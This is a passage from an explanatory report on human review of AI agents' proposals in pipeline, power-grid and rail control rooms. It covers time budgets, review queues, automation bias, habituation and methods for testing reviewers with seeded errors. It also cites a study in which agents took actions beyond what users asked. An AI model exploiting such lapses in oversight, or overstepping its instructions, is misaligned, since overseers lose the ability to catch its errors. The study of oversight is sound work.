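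It could instead let the agent stop the pumps at once, within limits that engineers have approved, and leave the controller to decide whether to shut the valves, which is harder to undo. The agent sends the stop command at 2:10, and the pumps have stopped by 2:13, when 16 cubic metres have escaped. If the leak then slows to one cubic metre a minute, the valves don't have to be shut until 2:37. Allowing a minute for the command and four for the valves to close, the controller can decide between 2:11 and 2:32, which gives 21 minutes instead of seven.

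This won't always work. At six cubic metres a minute, 40 cubic metres escape in under seven minutes, but communication and equipment movement alone take eight. No controller could review the plan fast enough, and even an automatic shutdown would come too late to protect the river. The remedy would have to be physical, such as faster valves or a bigger ditch.

### From milliseconds to hours

| Time to harm | Example | What a person can realistically approve |
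|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A short circuit on a power line, which relays and breakers usually clear in about a tenth of a second | The relay's settings, in advance |
| Seconds | A runaway rise or fall in voltage | The automatic response and the reserves behind it, in advance |
| Minutes | An overloaded line or a leaking pipeline | Single actions, if a slow review fits; otherwise the limits within which software acts |
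| Hours or days | A request to take a transformer out of service next week | Each proposal, with time to question it |

One incident can span several of these rows. In Ohio in 2003, the wider cascade began an hour after the first line failure that afternoon and was essentially over eight minutes later. People had time to decide to cut off customers before the cascade, but hardly any once it began.

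*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) observes that companies secured critical infrastructure assuming that decisions move at a human pace, and that AI working at machine speed upsets this assumption. That is true of the decisions, but most of the physical limits in the table are older than AI agents. For example, a valve will still take four minutes to close even if an agent drafts the closure in seconds.

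### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout happened too fast for anyone to approve each action. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence of events from the final report by the expert panel that ENTSO-E convened.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 and 12:19 to 12:22 | Power swings back and forth across the grid. Control-room staff damp the swings, but their measures push the voltage up |
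| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb, and large renewable plants begin to reduce their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several regions |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
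| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current links to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The plants had been absorbing reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that supports voltage without doing useful work. Whenever one disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and the next plant's protection disconnected it too.

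Twenty-two seconds passed between the Granada transformer event and the loss of step. Counting from 12:32:00 gives 79 seconds. Neither figure subtracts time for detection, communication or switching. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, adds that voltage in Spain was more than 10 per cent above its nominal level for 16 seconds. Europe's official incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds.

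EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) reports that in one ten-minute period earlier that day, control-room staff disconnected 17 shunt reactors, reconnected five lines and changed two settings on direct-current links. That is 24 actions, or one every 25 seconds. At that rate, they could have completed about three in the final 79 seconds, provided they didn't pause to check how each one affected the voltage. The same limit would have applied to an AI agent that proposed the reactors one at a time and waited for approval. EPRI is a US research institute. Two Spanish utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for its review and had an interest in where the blame fell, but the count comes from the panel's earlier factual report.

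Staff did have time earlier in the day, but they lacked some of the information they needed to use it. They had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes before, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. According to pv magazine, they could not see in real time how far the generators were falling short of the reactive power the system required. EPRI notes that the tools control rooms use to test the grid against possible failures typically run every five, ten or fifteen minutes, so several quick switching actions can leave the grid in a state that has not yet been tested. EPRI does not know which tools the Spanish control room had. This suggests that an agent's proposals, if based on the last completed test, could be out of date before anyone read them.

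The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors. In Sweden, according to EPRI, 35 such devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse. But speed is not enough. The load shedding in Spain and Portugal was also automatic, and it failed because engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation, whereas cutting off customers tends to raise a voltage that is already too high.

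People's best chance to prevent the blackout came before 12:32. The panel's simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have stopped the cascade. In recordings that Endesa gave to EPRI, transmission staff said that the south was short of plants able to control voltage, and that the market's order for starting plants was an obstacle to getting more. A person could take minutes or hours to decide whether to start another plant anyway, and could answer for that decision.

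### The credit for answering an alarm

Operators of chemical plants and refineries have long had to decide how far to rely on a person to respond to an alarm. Their rules for this are the most developed available, but they do not automatically apply to railways, power grids or the review of an agent's proposals, so using them there is an inference.

Calculating the reviewer's time starts with the *process safety time*. IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in the process industries, defines this as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) measures from the alarm instead. It divides the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by how fast the reading is changing. In its example, the pressure alarm on a distillation column sounds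 at 0.9 bar and the column's limit is 5.3 bar. If the pressure rose by 0.5 bar a minute (an invented rate), that would leave about nine minutes. A company that measures from the alarm has already excluded detection time, so it must not subtract it again.

Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults on the column and its associated equipment, and concluded that none of the three alarms could count as an effective layer of protection. Each fault left far less time to respond than the 20 to 30 minutes that the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, recommended as the minimum for a safety alarm. Under that guide and ISA-18.2, the American alarm-management standard, a team is supposed to review each alarm while designing the plant and record its cause, consequence, response time and required action.

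Other guidance accepts shorter times. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) usually calls for more than five minutes for a response from the control room and more than ten for one out in the plant. It also limits the response to half of the process safety time. If the person has less than 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and act, a company needs further evidence before it claims the standard credit. *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) gives 10 to 15 minutes as the norm and says that a process safety time of ten seconds requires automation. The minimum is a matter of judgment, but none of these figures would allow credit for a human response to the final minute in Spain.

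An operator's response to an alarm is normally credited with reducing risk by a factor of ten, meaning that it fails no more than one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the UK safety regulator, classes an alarm and response credited with more than that as a safety instrumented system, which has to meet IEC 61511. If a mistake that could cause an accident happens once in ten years, the alarm response reduces the expected accidents to one in 100 years. If the company tolerates only one in 1,000 years, another safeguard, usually an automatic trip, has to provide the remaining factor of ten.

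The one-in-ten allowance has to cover every way the response can fail, including wrong decisions and alarms that don't sound. If one review in twenty is late, late reviews alone use up half the allowance. This is a reason to treat the 95th percentile as a minimum.

Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, offers a test very close to the time budget. The total time for detection, decision and action must fit within the time allowed, or the response earns no credit. The decision time is fixed at five minutes where the fault needs little or no diagnosis and ten where the plant is complex, so the company cannot choose an optimistic figure. The ten minutes reflect older research on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90 per cent chance of a correct diagnosis within 10 minutes and 99 per cent within 40.

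In the leak example, the controller is allowed ten minutes because the meter makes diagnosis necessary. The draft adds one minute, the commands one and the equipment six, for a total of 18. Only 15 minutes are available between the alarm and the deadline, so the controller's approval gets no credit. If the agent stops the pumps first, the valve decision needs 16 of the 27 minutes available. That passes, though it is more than half the available time, the limit Bridges and colleagues prefer.

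Bridges gives credit for responses that the company has written down and its staff have practised, but none for diagnosing a novel fault, however much time there is. So when an AI agent makes an unusual proposal, which is the kind that most needs a human check, the company has the least basis for assuming that the check will work. The controller should still review the proposal, but the company's risk calculation should not depend on the controller catching an error.

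Bridges and colleagues also require that no single failure can disable two layers of protection, so an agent and a controller do not count as two safeguards if they both rely on the meter at station B.

### When an agent multiplies the proposals

A time budget assumes that the reviewer can start straight away. An agent that produces proposals faster than people ever did may leave each one waiting behind others. The simplest standard model of a waiting line, called an M/M/1 queue, gives the average time from a proposal's arrival to the decision on it:

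mean time to a decision = s / (1 − rs)

If *s* is the mean review time and *r* is the rate at which proposals arrive, reviews take up a share *rs* of the reviewer's time, and the mean time to a decision is *s* / (1 − *rs*). With reviews averaging four minutes and 12 proposals an hour, or 0.2 a minute, the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time. The mean time to a decision is then 4 / (1 − 0.8), or 20 minutes.

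| Proposals an hour | Share of time spent reviewing | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes |
| 15 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Increasing the rate from 12 proposals an hour to 14 triples the average delay. The reviewer then has little slack, so a backlog from one long review takes a long time to clear. In this model, one proposal in twenty waits about three times the average or longer. At 12 proposals an hour, that is a wait of at least about an hour.

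The model assumes one reviewer, who handles proposals in order, takes no breaks and has no other work. Proposals arrive independently and at random, at a constant average rate. Many reviews are short and a few are very long. If every review took exactly four minutes, the averages would fall to 12 minutes at 12 proposals an hour and 32 minutes at 14. The formula gives long-run averages. At 14 proposals an hour, a queue that started empty would need days to settle at its average, so a controller on a single 12-hour shift would usually see shorter delays, unless each shift handed its backlog to the next.

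The least realistic assumption is that proposals arrive independently. When a storm takes out a power line, the overloads, voltage alarms and proposed remedies arrive together. Suppose an agent's 12 proposals for the hour all arrive at once. The reviewer needs 48 minutes to clear them, and the average proposal waits 26 minutes for a decision, even if the queue was empty beforehand. Such clusters form because something has gone wrong, which is also when time budgets are shortest. The leak plan allows seven minutes, so it would fail with just two ordinary reviews ahead of it. A yearly check of the controller's average workload would not show the problem.

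Proposals also become outdated while they wait in a queue. The reviewer may approve the third proposal after the first has fixed the overload, and cause another overload. Each proposal should carry an expiry time, and the agent should withdraw it if the readings behind it change. Reviewing the most urgent proposals first also helps, if the agent ranks them correctly. An agent that has mistaken a leak for a meter fault may put it at the bottom of the list.

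Under the same assumptions, adding a second reviewer to share one queue of 14 proposals an hour would cut the average time to a decision from 60 minutes to about five. The reviewers would need to coordinate, since two approvals that are each sensible alone can conflict. Bridges and colleagues ask for extra validation when an emergency response involves several people.

Having the agent make fewer proposals is cheaper. It can group proposals that concern the same fault, or handle small, reversible adjustments itself within approved limits. The cheapest change is for the one reviewer to work faster. At 14 proposals an hour, cutting each review from four minutes to three would reduce the average delay from 60 minutes to ten, which gives a busy controller a strong reason to look less closely.

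## How review weakens with pressure and repetition

Even reviewers with enough time may not check a proposal properly. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers automate a task partly because people do it unreliably, then leave a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. That person has to stay alert while almost nothing happens and then use a skill they seldom practise.

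Researchers have since studied five processes that can weaken a review. People check less under a deadline, approve out of habit after a run of correct advice, miss errors because errors are rare, lose track of what the equipment is doing, and lose the skill to do the job themselves. These need different remedies, since more time may help a rushed controller but not one who has forgotten how to diagnose a leak.

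Much of the research concerns automation bias, in which people miss problems that the automation missed or accept its advice despite contrary evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010 and found the bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions to check the automation could prevent it.

### Less checking under a deadline

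Checking a recommendation takes much longer than accepting it, so a deadline favours acceptance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid, and varied the aid's reliability and the time pressure. Participants under pressure depended more on the aid, which improved the results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

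In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) found that people searched less of the display when they were under time pressure, and also when they had an automated aid. Time pressure did not reduce their accuracy, because the aid was highly reliable. But people working with the aid always did worse than the aid alone, which suggests that they sometimes overruled it when it was right.

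Accepting advice from a very good aid without much checking can therefore be sensible. But control room operators have difficulty knowing whether the agent is good at the problem on the screen. A pipeline may go years without a rupture, so an agent can have an excellent record on pump adjustments and almost no record on ruptures.

The best recent experiment on professionals comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later while seeing an AI's estimate. In each round, half the images had a time limit.

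The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases, an expert who had been right without the AI switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. The time limit did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

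A pathologist judging a still image has an easier job than a controller whose readings change during the review. The experiment also took place online, with no patient waiting for the result. It is reasonable to expect deadlines to increase controllers' reliance somewhat, but the 7 per cent figure does not apply to them.

Rosbach and colleagues describe earlier findings on time pressure as mixed, and the timing of the AI's recommendation may explain part of the disagreement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, reviews experiments in which people short of time seemed to keep to the AI's recommendation if they saw it at the start, and to their own decision if the recommendation came later.

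A company could ask the controller to record a diagnosis before opening the agent's draft. In the fictional 2:10 a.m. leak alarm, the controller might write "possible leak, check meter" and then see whether the agent agrees. But this takes time, and in another experiment in the same review, people under time pressure responded faster and with similar accuracy when they saw the AI's advice first. Recording a diagnosis first therefore suits a decision with 21 minutes available much better than one with seven.

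In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide but tended to defer more to incorrect AI advice. This was a trend rather than a firm finding, but it gives no reason to expect that the seriousness of a shutdown will by itself make a controller sceptical of the AI's advice.

### Approval that becomes a habit

A person who checks an agent's advice a hundred times and finds nothing wrong learns that checking is seldom useful. They may then check less even when they have plenty of time.

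In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used a simulated flight task to test how well people monitor automation. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while automation watched the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. They caught about a third of these misses when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Participants who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of the misses, so the problem arose from combining steady automation with other work, as control-room operators usually do.

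NERC's 2024 white paper on AI warned that system operators may similarly begin by checking each recommendation and end by simply pressing the button. In slides from a US national laboratory, published by NASPI (2021), a grid-measurement initiative, the speaker argued that someone who presses a red button every two minutes for 90 minutes will make mistakes because of fatigue rather than difficulty. Both claims are expert opinion, and NERC did not measure the change it described.

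The largest published measurements come from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user's permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans differently from repeated permission prompts.

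Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

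The testers stopped only six commands that the checker would have allowed. If both had reviewed every command, together they would have caught 943, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the checker alone.

Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to controllers. The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would not damage anything of theirs. Those who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start, which would exaggerate the decline. Anthropic was also arguing for switching its customers to the automated checker. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and a pipeline shutdown is much closer to that category.

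Code review, in which a programmer reads a proposed change before it joins the main program, is slower. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 11,429 reviews over seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents.

| | First tenth of each person's reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Sent back for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
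| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over the same period, these projects approved a falling share of changes written by people, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues think habit fits the pattern better than earned trust, because reviewers also commented less. But several of the agents were updated during 2025, and the researchers had no measure of the code's quality. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments could be the right response. Even at the end, reviewers approved fewer than half of the agents' changes, and 28 per cent of reviewers had become stricter.

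Experience may also change how people supervise. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of inspecting every step. Programmers can usually undo what the agent did before they interrupted it, but a pipeline controller cannot undo an oil spill.

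People can also approve bad actions before approving becomes a habit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who were asked to approve each action separately let through 40.3 per cent of these overreaching actions. They saw only 18 prompts, so poor judgement of what the task required seems a likelier cause than fatigue.

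Yan also tested standing rules, which users set before the day began. Under these rules, about 60 per cent of the excessive actions went ahead. Users could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most of the decisions still came back to them. Pipeline engineers who set an operating envelope know far more about their equipment than these users knew about software permissions, but an envelope that refers every difficult decision to the controller will have the same weakness.

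### Errors too rare to notice

Even a conscientious reviewer can miss a kind of error that rarely occurs. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images for target objects. People missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent of the images did.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game. Players found 92 per cent of the targets that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites evidence of the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

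People may miss rare targets because they expect to find nothing, so they stop searching sooner or need stronger evidence before they report one. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* attributes most misses to lapses of attention, which become more common when targets are rare.

This has an awkward consequence for AI agents, because improving an agent makes its errors rarer and so makes the reviewer worse at catching them. The overall result can still be safer. Applying the 2005 miss rates to 1,000 proposals gives a rough idea:

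| Share of proposals that are wrong | Wrong proposals | Caught by the reviewer | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 465 | 35 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

Far fewer errors get past the reviewer with the better agent, even though the reviewer misses a larger share of the errors it makes. But a company that assumed the reviewer would still miss only 7 per cent of errors would expect fewer than one missed error per 1,000 proposals, when there would actually be three.

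A baggage screener knows what a gun looks like, but a controller may see nothing odd in a faulty shutdown plan, such as one based on a meter that someone recalibrated that afternoon. This could make rare errors even harder for a controller to catch. However, a controller reviews far fewer items than a screener and can telephone someone beside the equipment.

### Losing track of the equipment

People who watch software choose actions may not know what state the equipment is in, as they roughly would if they chose each action themselves. If the software fails, they have to work it out then. Human-factors researchers call this the *out-of-the-loop* problem.

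In a 1995 study, Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system to help with navigation decisions, at several levels of automation, and then made the system fail. People who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Those who had kept more control over the decisions lost less of their understanding. The researchers attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving answers instead of actively working them out.

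*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a moving control task, which is somewhat closer to running a pipeline. In normal conditions, people performed best when the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people who had not helped carry out the actions recovered less well. A company that judged an agent only in normal conditions would therefore see the better performance but miss the weaker recovery from failures.

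Suppose an agent has spent five hours adjusting the pumps on the fictional pipeline and hands control back at 2:10 a.m. because two readings conflict. The controller can see that the pressure has fallen but may not know that the agent slowed a pump at 1:50, which could explain part of the fall. An outgoing colleague would probably have mentioned it, and an agent should supply at least the same information. Even then, the controller has to absorb five hours of decisions in a few minutes. It would be better for the controller to choose some of the adjustments during the night.

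### Losing the skill

Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become inexperienced. This loss of skill is slower than the other four processes, and an extra hour to think will not reverse it.

In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' instrument-scanning and hand-flying skills were mostly intact, although they reported practising them infrequently. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising an instrument failure.

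If the same is true of controllers, they will remember how to close a valve long after they have forgotten how to tell a leak from column separation. A yearly exercise that runs through a list of manual commands would then test the skill they are least likely to lose.

A 2025 study from Poland suggests that diagnostic skill can fade quickly. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics introduced an AI tool that points out possible growths. The share in which the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could account for some of the fall. Doctors perform colonoscopies far more often than controllers diagnose ruptures, so controllers have fewer chances to maintain their skill.

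### Studies of grid and rail staff

There is much less evidence about control-room staff. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The respondents regarded automation as essential but worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some were hesitant because they had dealt with too many tools and with outdated ones. Hesitant staff may at first be more likely to ignore a good recommendation than to accept a bad one.

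In *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022) tested an early neural-network tool that recommends how to keep the grid within its limits if a piece of equipment fails. They measured the user's trust, workload, heart rate and decisions. The pilot tried out the method on one participant, so it can't be used to estimate how often system operators accept bad advice.

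In a 2015 rail simulator experiment, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson compared three levels of signalling automation. Signallers reported lower workload as automation increased, and their performance varied least at the highest level, even when traffic was disrupted. These results favour automation, but handling disrupted traffic doesn't show how signallers would respond if the automation set the wrong route with no sign of uncertainty.

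None of these three studies measured how often working staff approve a wrong recommendation, so the experiments on programmers, students and doctors have to stand in for that evidence. Training should make control-room staff harder to mislead than most of those participants, but only to a limited extent. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online crowd workers on teaching decisions. When an AI label shown on its own was wrong, tutors made the wrong decision in 66 per cent of cases and crowd workers in about 76 per cent.

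### Pressure from the organisation

A company can weaken review without telling anyone to check less, most simply by giving reviewers more work once an agent saves them time. If an agent takes over pump adjustments that used to fill half of a controller's shift, and the company then assigns the controller a second pipeline, the controller has no more time for review than before but twice as much equipment to track. Participants in the 1993 flight experiment caught nearly all of the automation's misses when they had no other tasks, but only a third when they did.

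Companies buy agents partly to get more done with the same staff, so they have an incentive to use the time saved to increase output. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted its automated checker submit about 25 per cent more code changes, and presents this as a benefit. It may well be one for software, but a control room that used all the time it saved to increase output would have none left for unusual cases.

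Production targets put subtler pressure on controllers. An hour's shutdown of the fictional pipeline delays 1,500 cubic metres of oil. If one leak alarm in 20 is genuine, a controller who stops the line at every alarm will stop it unnecessarily 19 times out of 20. A manager can calculate the cost of each unnecessary stop, and a customer may complain about it. When a stop prevents a spill, it may be hard to show afterwards how bad the spill would have been.

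Under those conditions, a controller can learn to wait for more evidence even if nobody orders them to keep pumping. An agent's reassuring explanation for an alarm then gives them a defensible reason to do what the company already seems to want. At Marshall, staff had become used to ignoring the ten-minute shutdown rule.

Stopping the line against an agent's advice carries a further personal risk, because a controller who turns out to be wrong can't point to the advice as a defence, as one who followed bad advice could. But concern for reputation can also make people less likely to follow advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to care how others saw them followed an AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. Their performance fell, because the AI was right 85 per cent of the time and the answers they chose instead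 were right only about 25 per cent of the time. In a control room, the effect probably depends on whether colleagues admire people who trust the system or people who doubt it.

A pipeline company can reduce the personal risk to controllers of ordering a shutdown, much as US rail rules let track workers refuse to work on track they doubt is protected. It could promise not to discipline a controller for any shutdown ordered in good faith, and leave such shutdowns out of performance reviews. The experiments don't show how much this would improve the review of AI proposals, but it would remove one reason to approve them.

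### Which remedies work

Explanations are the most popular remedy for over-reliance but among the least dependable. *AI Knows Best?* found that wrong suggestions misled people whether they came as a bare label, with written reasoning or with the relevant text highlighted. Highlighting made no notable difference to over-reliance. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a controller has little time to test the explanation. It is more useful if it names the evidence that would prove it wrong, such as the reading on a second pressure gauge.

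Forced delays have a poor record, and a person who has already decided can just wait for the button to become available. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to stop people missing rare targets. Making people wait before they answered did not eliminate the problem, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Recording them on video improved detection overall, but they still did worse when targets were rare.

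Letting people correct an answer they have just given may catch some slips. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, one experiment eliminated the tendency to miss rare targets this way, but later work found only a marginal benefit when the task was hard. An undo button could therefore help a controller who clicked too quickly, but it is unlikely to help one who has misread the situation.

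Becker and colleagues cite one study in which adding a second reader reduced the rare-target problem and another in which it did not. If two people each miss 30 per cent of errors independently, both will miss only 9 per cent. But two controllers who look at the same screen, trust the same agent and each expect the other to check may miss nearly the same errors. A second reviewer is more likely to help if they reach a conclusion before seeing the first person's answer, but this doubles the staff time and may not fit within a short deadline.

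Independent data removes one source of shared error, but only if people use it. In a 1999 experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid and a set of gauges. They told the students that the gauges were completely reliable but the aid was not. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, the students still followed it about two-thirds of the time. Much the same happened at Marshall.

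An automatic stop triggered by a second gauge is safer because the controller has to deal with the conflict instead of noticing it. Such a stop is like the intervention points in the December 2025 guidance. A separate program can also handle routine prompts, which leaves the controller with fewer and more substantial decisions. This approach is consistent with Claude Code users rejecting plans much more often than single commands. But a program will catch only the conflicts its designers thought to include.

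The most promising way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to add artificial ones, so that errors become more common. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the ordinary trials. In some blocks they added 50 trials with feedback, either scattered among the ordinary ones or grouped in the middle. In those blocks, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, with no rise in false alarms. The benefit came mainly from making Ts seem more common rather than from the feedback.

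This remedy worked only when the added targets resembled the real ones, so seeding an agent's proposals with faulty valve sequences would probably not help controllers spot a misread meter. An earlier version, reviewed in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, was the only one of seven manipulations that increased the detection of rare targets, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did no better than having two people screen each image. Unlike a letter search, a control room would also need a safeguard to keep a deliberately wrong command from reaching a real valve if a controller approves it.

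The remedy with the clearest logic for lost awareness and lost skill is to have people do some of the work. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy found in 1996 that returning an automated monitoring task to people for ten minutes made them better at catching the automation's later failures. A pipeline company could have controllers diagnose some ordinary alarms before they see the agent's answer. This would take some of the time the agent was supposed to save, so the company would have to plan staffing for it before assigning anyone a second pipeline.

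## How to test whether sign-off works

A second gauge, or a diagnosis the controller makes before seeing the agent's answer, may keep reviewers alert in one control room and have no effect in another, so the operating company has to test these measures in its own control rooms. The approval rate, the share of an agent's proposals that people let through, is the easiest figure to collect but shows very little about whether reviewers are alert.

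Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals and 30 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 30 and approves the other 970. A careless reviewer rejects 30 at random without reading any. Both have an approval rate of 97 per cent, but the careless reviewer stops, on average, only about one of the wrong proposals and blocks about 29 good ones.

Three other measures tell them apart:

- hit rate = wrong proposals rejected ÷ all wrong proposals
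- false rejection rate = right proposals rejected ÷ all right proposals
- share of errors removed = 1 − (wrong outcomes after review ÷ wrong proposals before review)

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Wrong proposals rejected, out of 30 | 30 | 0.9 |
| Right proposals rejected, out of 970 | 0 | 29.1 |
| Hit rate | 100% | 3% |
| False rejection rate | 0% | 3% |
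| Share of errors removed, if every rejection leads to the right action | 100% | 3% |

The last row overstates the random reviewer's performance because it doesn't count wrongly rejected proposals as errors. Rejecting a good proposal is itself an error if it leaves a leak running. If that happened every time, the random reviewer would miss 29.1 errors and add another 29.1. The total would be 58.2 wrong outcomes, compared with 30 from the agent alone, so the share of errors removed would be minus 94 per cent.

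Counting a reviewer's mistaken objections can also mislead. CISA and its partners advise companies to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and the same comparison is useful for people. If 30 of 1,000 proposals were faulty, a controller who caught 80 per cent of them and wrongly rejected 5 per cent of the sound ones would make 24 correct rejections and about 49 mistaken ones. A manager who saw that two in three objections were mistaken might conclude that the controller was obstructive, even though the controller had stopped four-fifths of the faulty proposals.

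A reviewer can raise the hit rate simply by rejecting more, so a company needs to report the hit rate and the false rejection rate together. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates a reviewer's *sensitivity*, the ability to tell wrong proposals from right ones, from their *criterion*, the amount of evidence they want before rejecting one. In the usual model, sensitivity is

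d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false rejection rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A reviewer who catches 84 per cent of errors and rejects 16 per cent of good proposals has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. So does one who catches 50 per cent and rejects 2.3 per cent. They could be the same person, equally able on both occasions but more reluctant to object on the second.

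According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), studies consistently find that people miss rare targets mainly because they become less willing to report one (a criterion shift), rather than because they get worse at recognising them. A controller could therefore catch 84 per cent of the errors in a test where half the proposals are wrong, but only half of them on an ordinary night, when errors are rare.

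### Writing the answers first

To measure a reviewer's hit rate, the share of wrong recommendations the reviewer catches, a company needs to run a test with seeded errors, which are recommendations made wrong on purpose. Nobody can calculate the rate from ordinary operation, because that would require knowing about the errors that everyone missed.

The nuclear industry has the closest established practice. In NUREG-0711, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains how its staff should review a plant's tests of a new or altered control room. Crews work through scenarios, usually on a simulator, to test the equipment, software, procedures and people together. The NRC wrote this guidance for reactors, so the idea that the same method could test sign-off on pipelines, railways or grids is an inference.

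Before running any scenario, the company should write down who ought to decide what. Some invented examples:

| Scenario | Who decides | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent blames a recalibrated meter for a real leak | Pipeline controller | Reject the diagnosis and stop the pumps |
| The agent proposes an unusual but correct way to relieve an overload | System operator | Approve it |
| The agent proposes removing the blocking from a track that the crew has not released | Train dispatcher | Refuse |
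| The agent advises waiting while failures are about to spread across the grid | System operator | Cut off some customers now |
| The agent proposes nothing while pressure falls | Pipeline controller | Act without it |

It helps to have two experienced people write the answers separately. If they disagree about who should decide, the company has found a gap in its procedures before the test begins.

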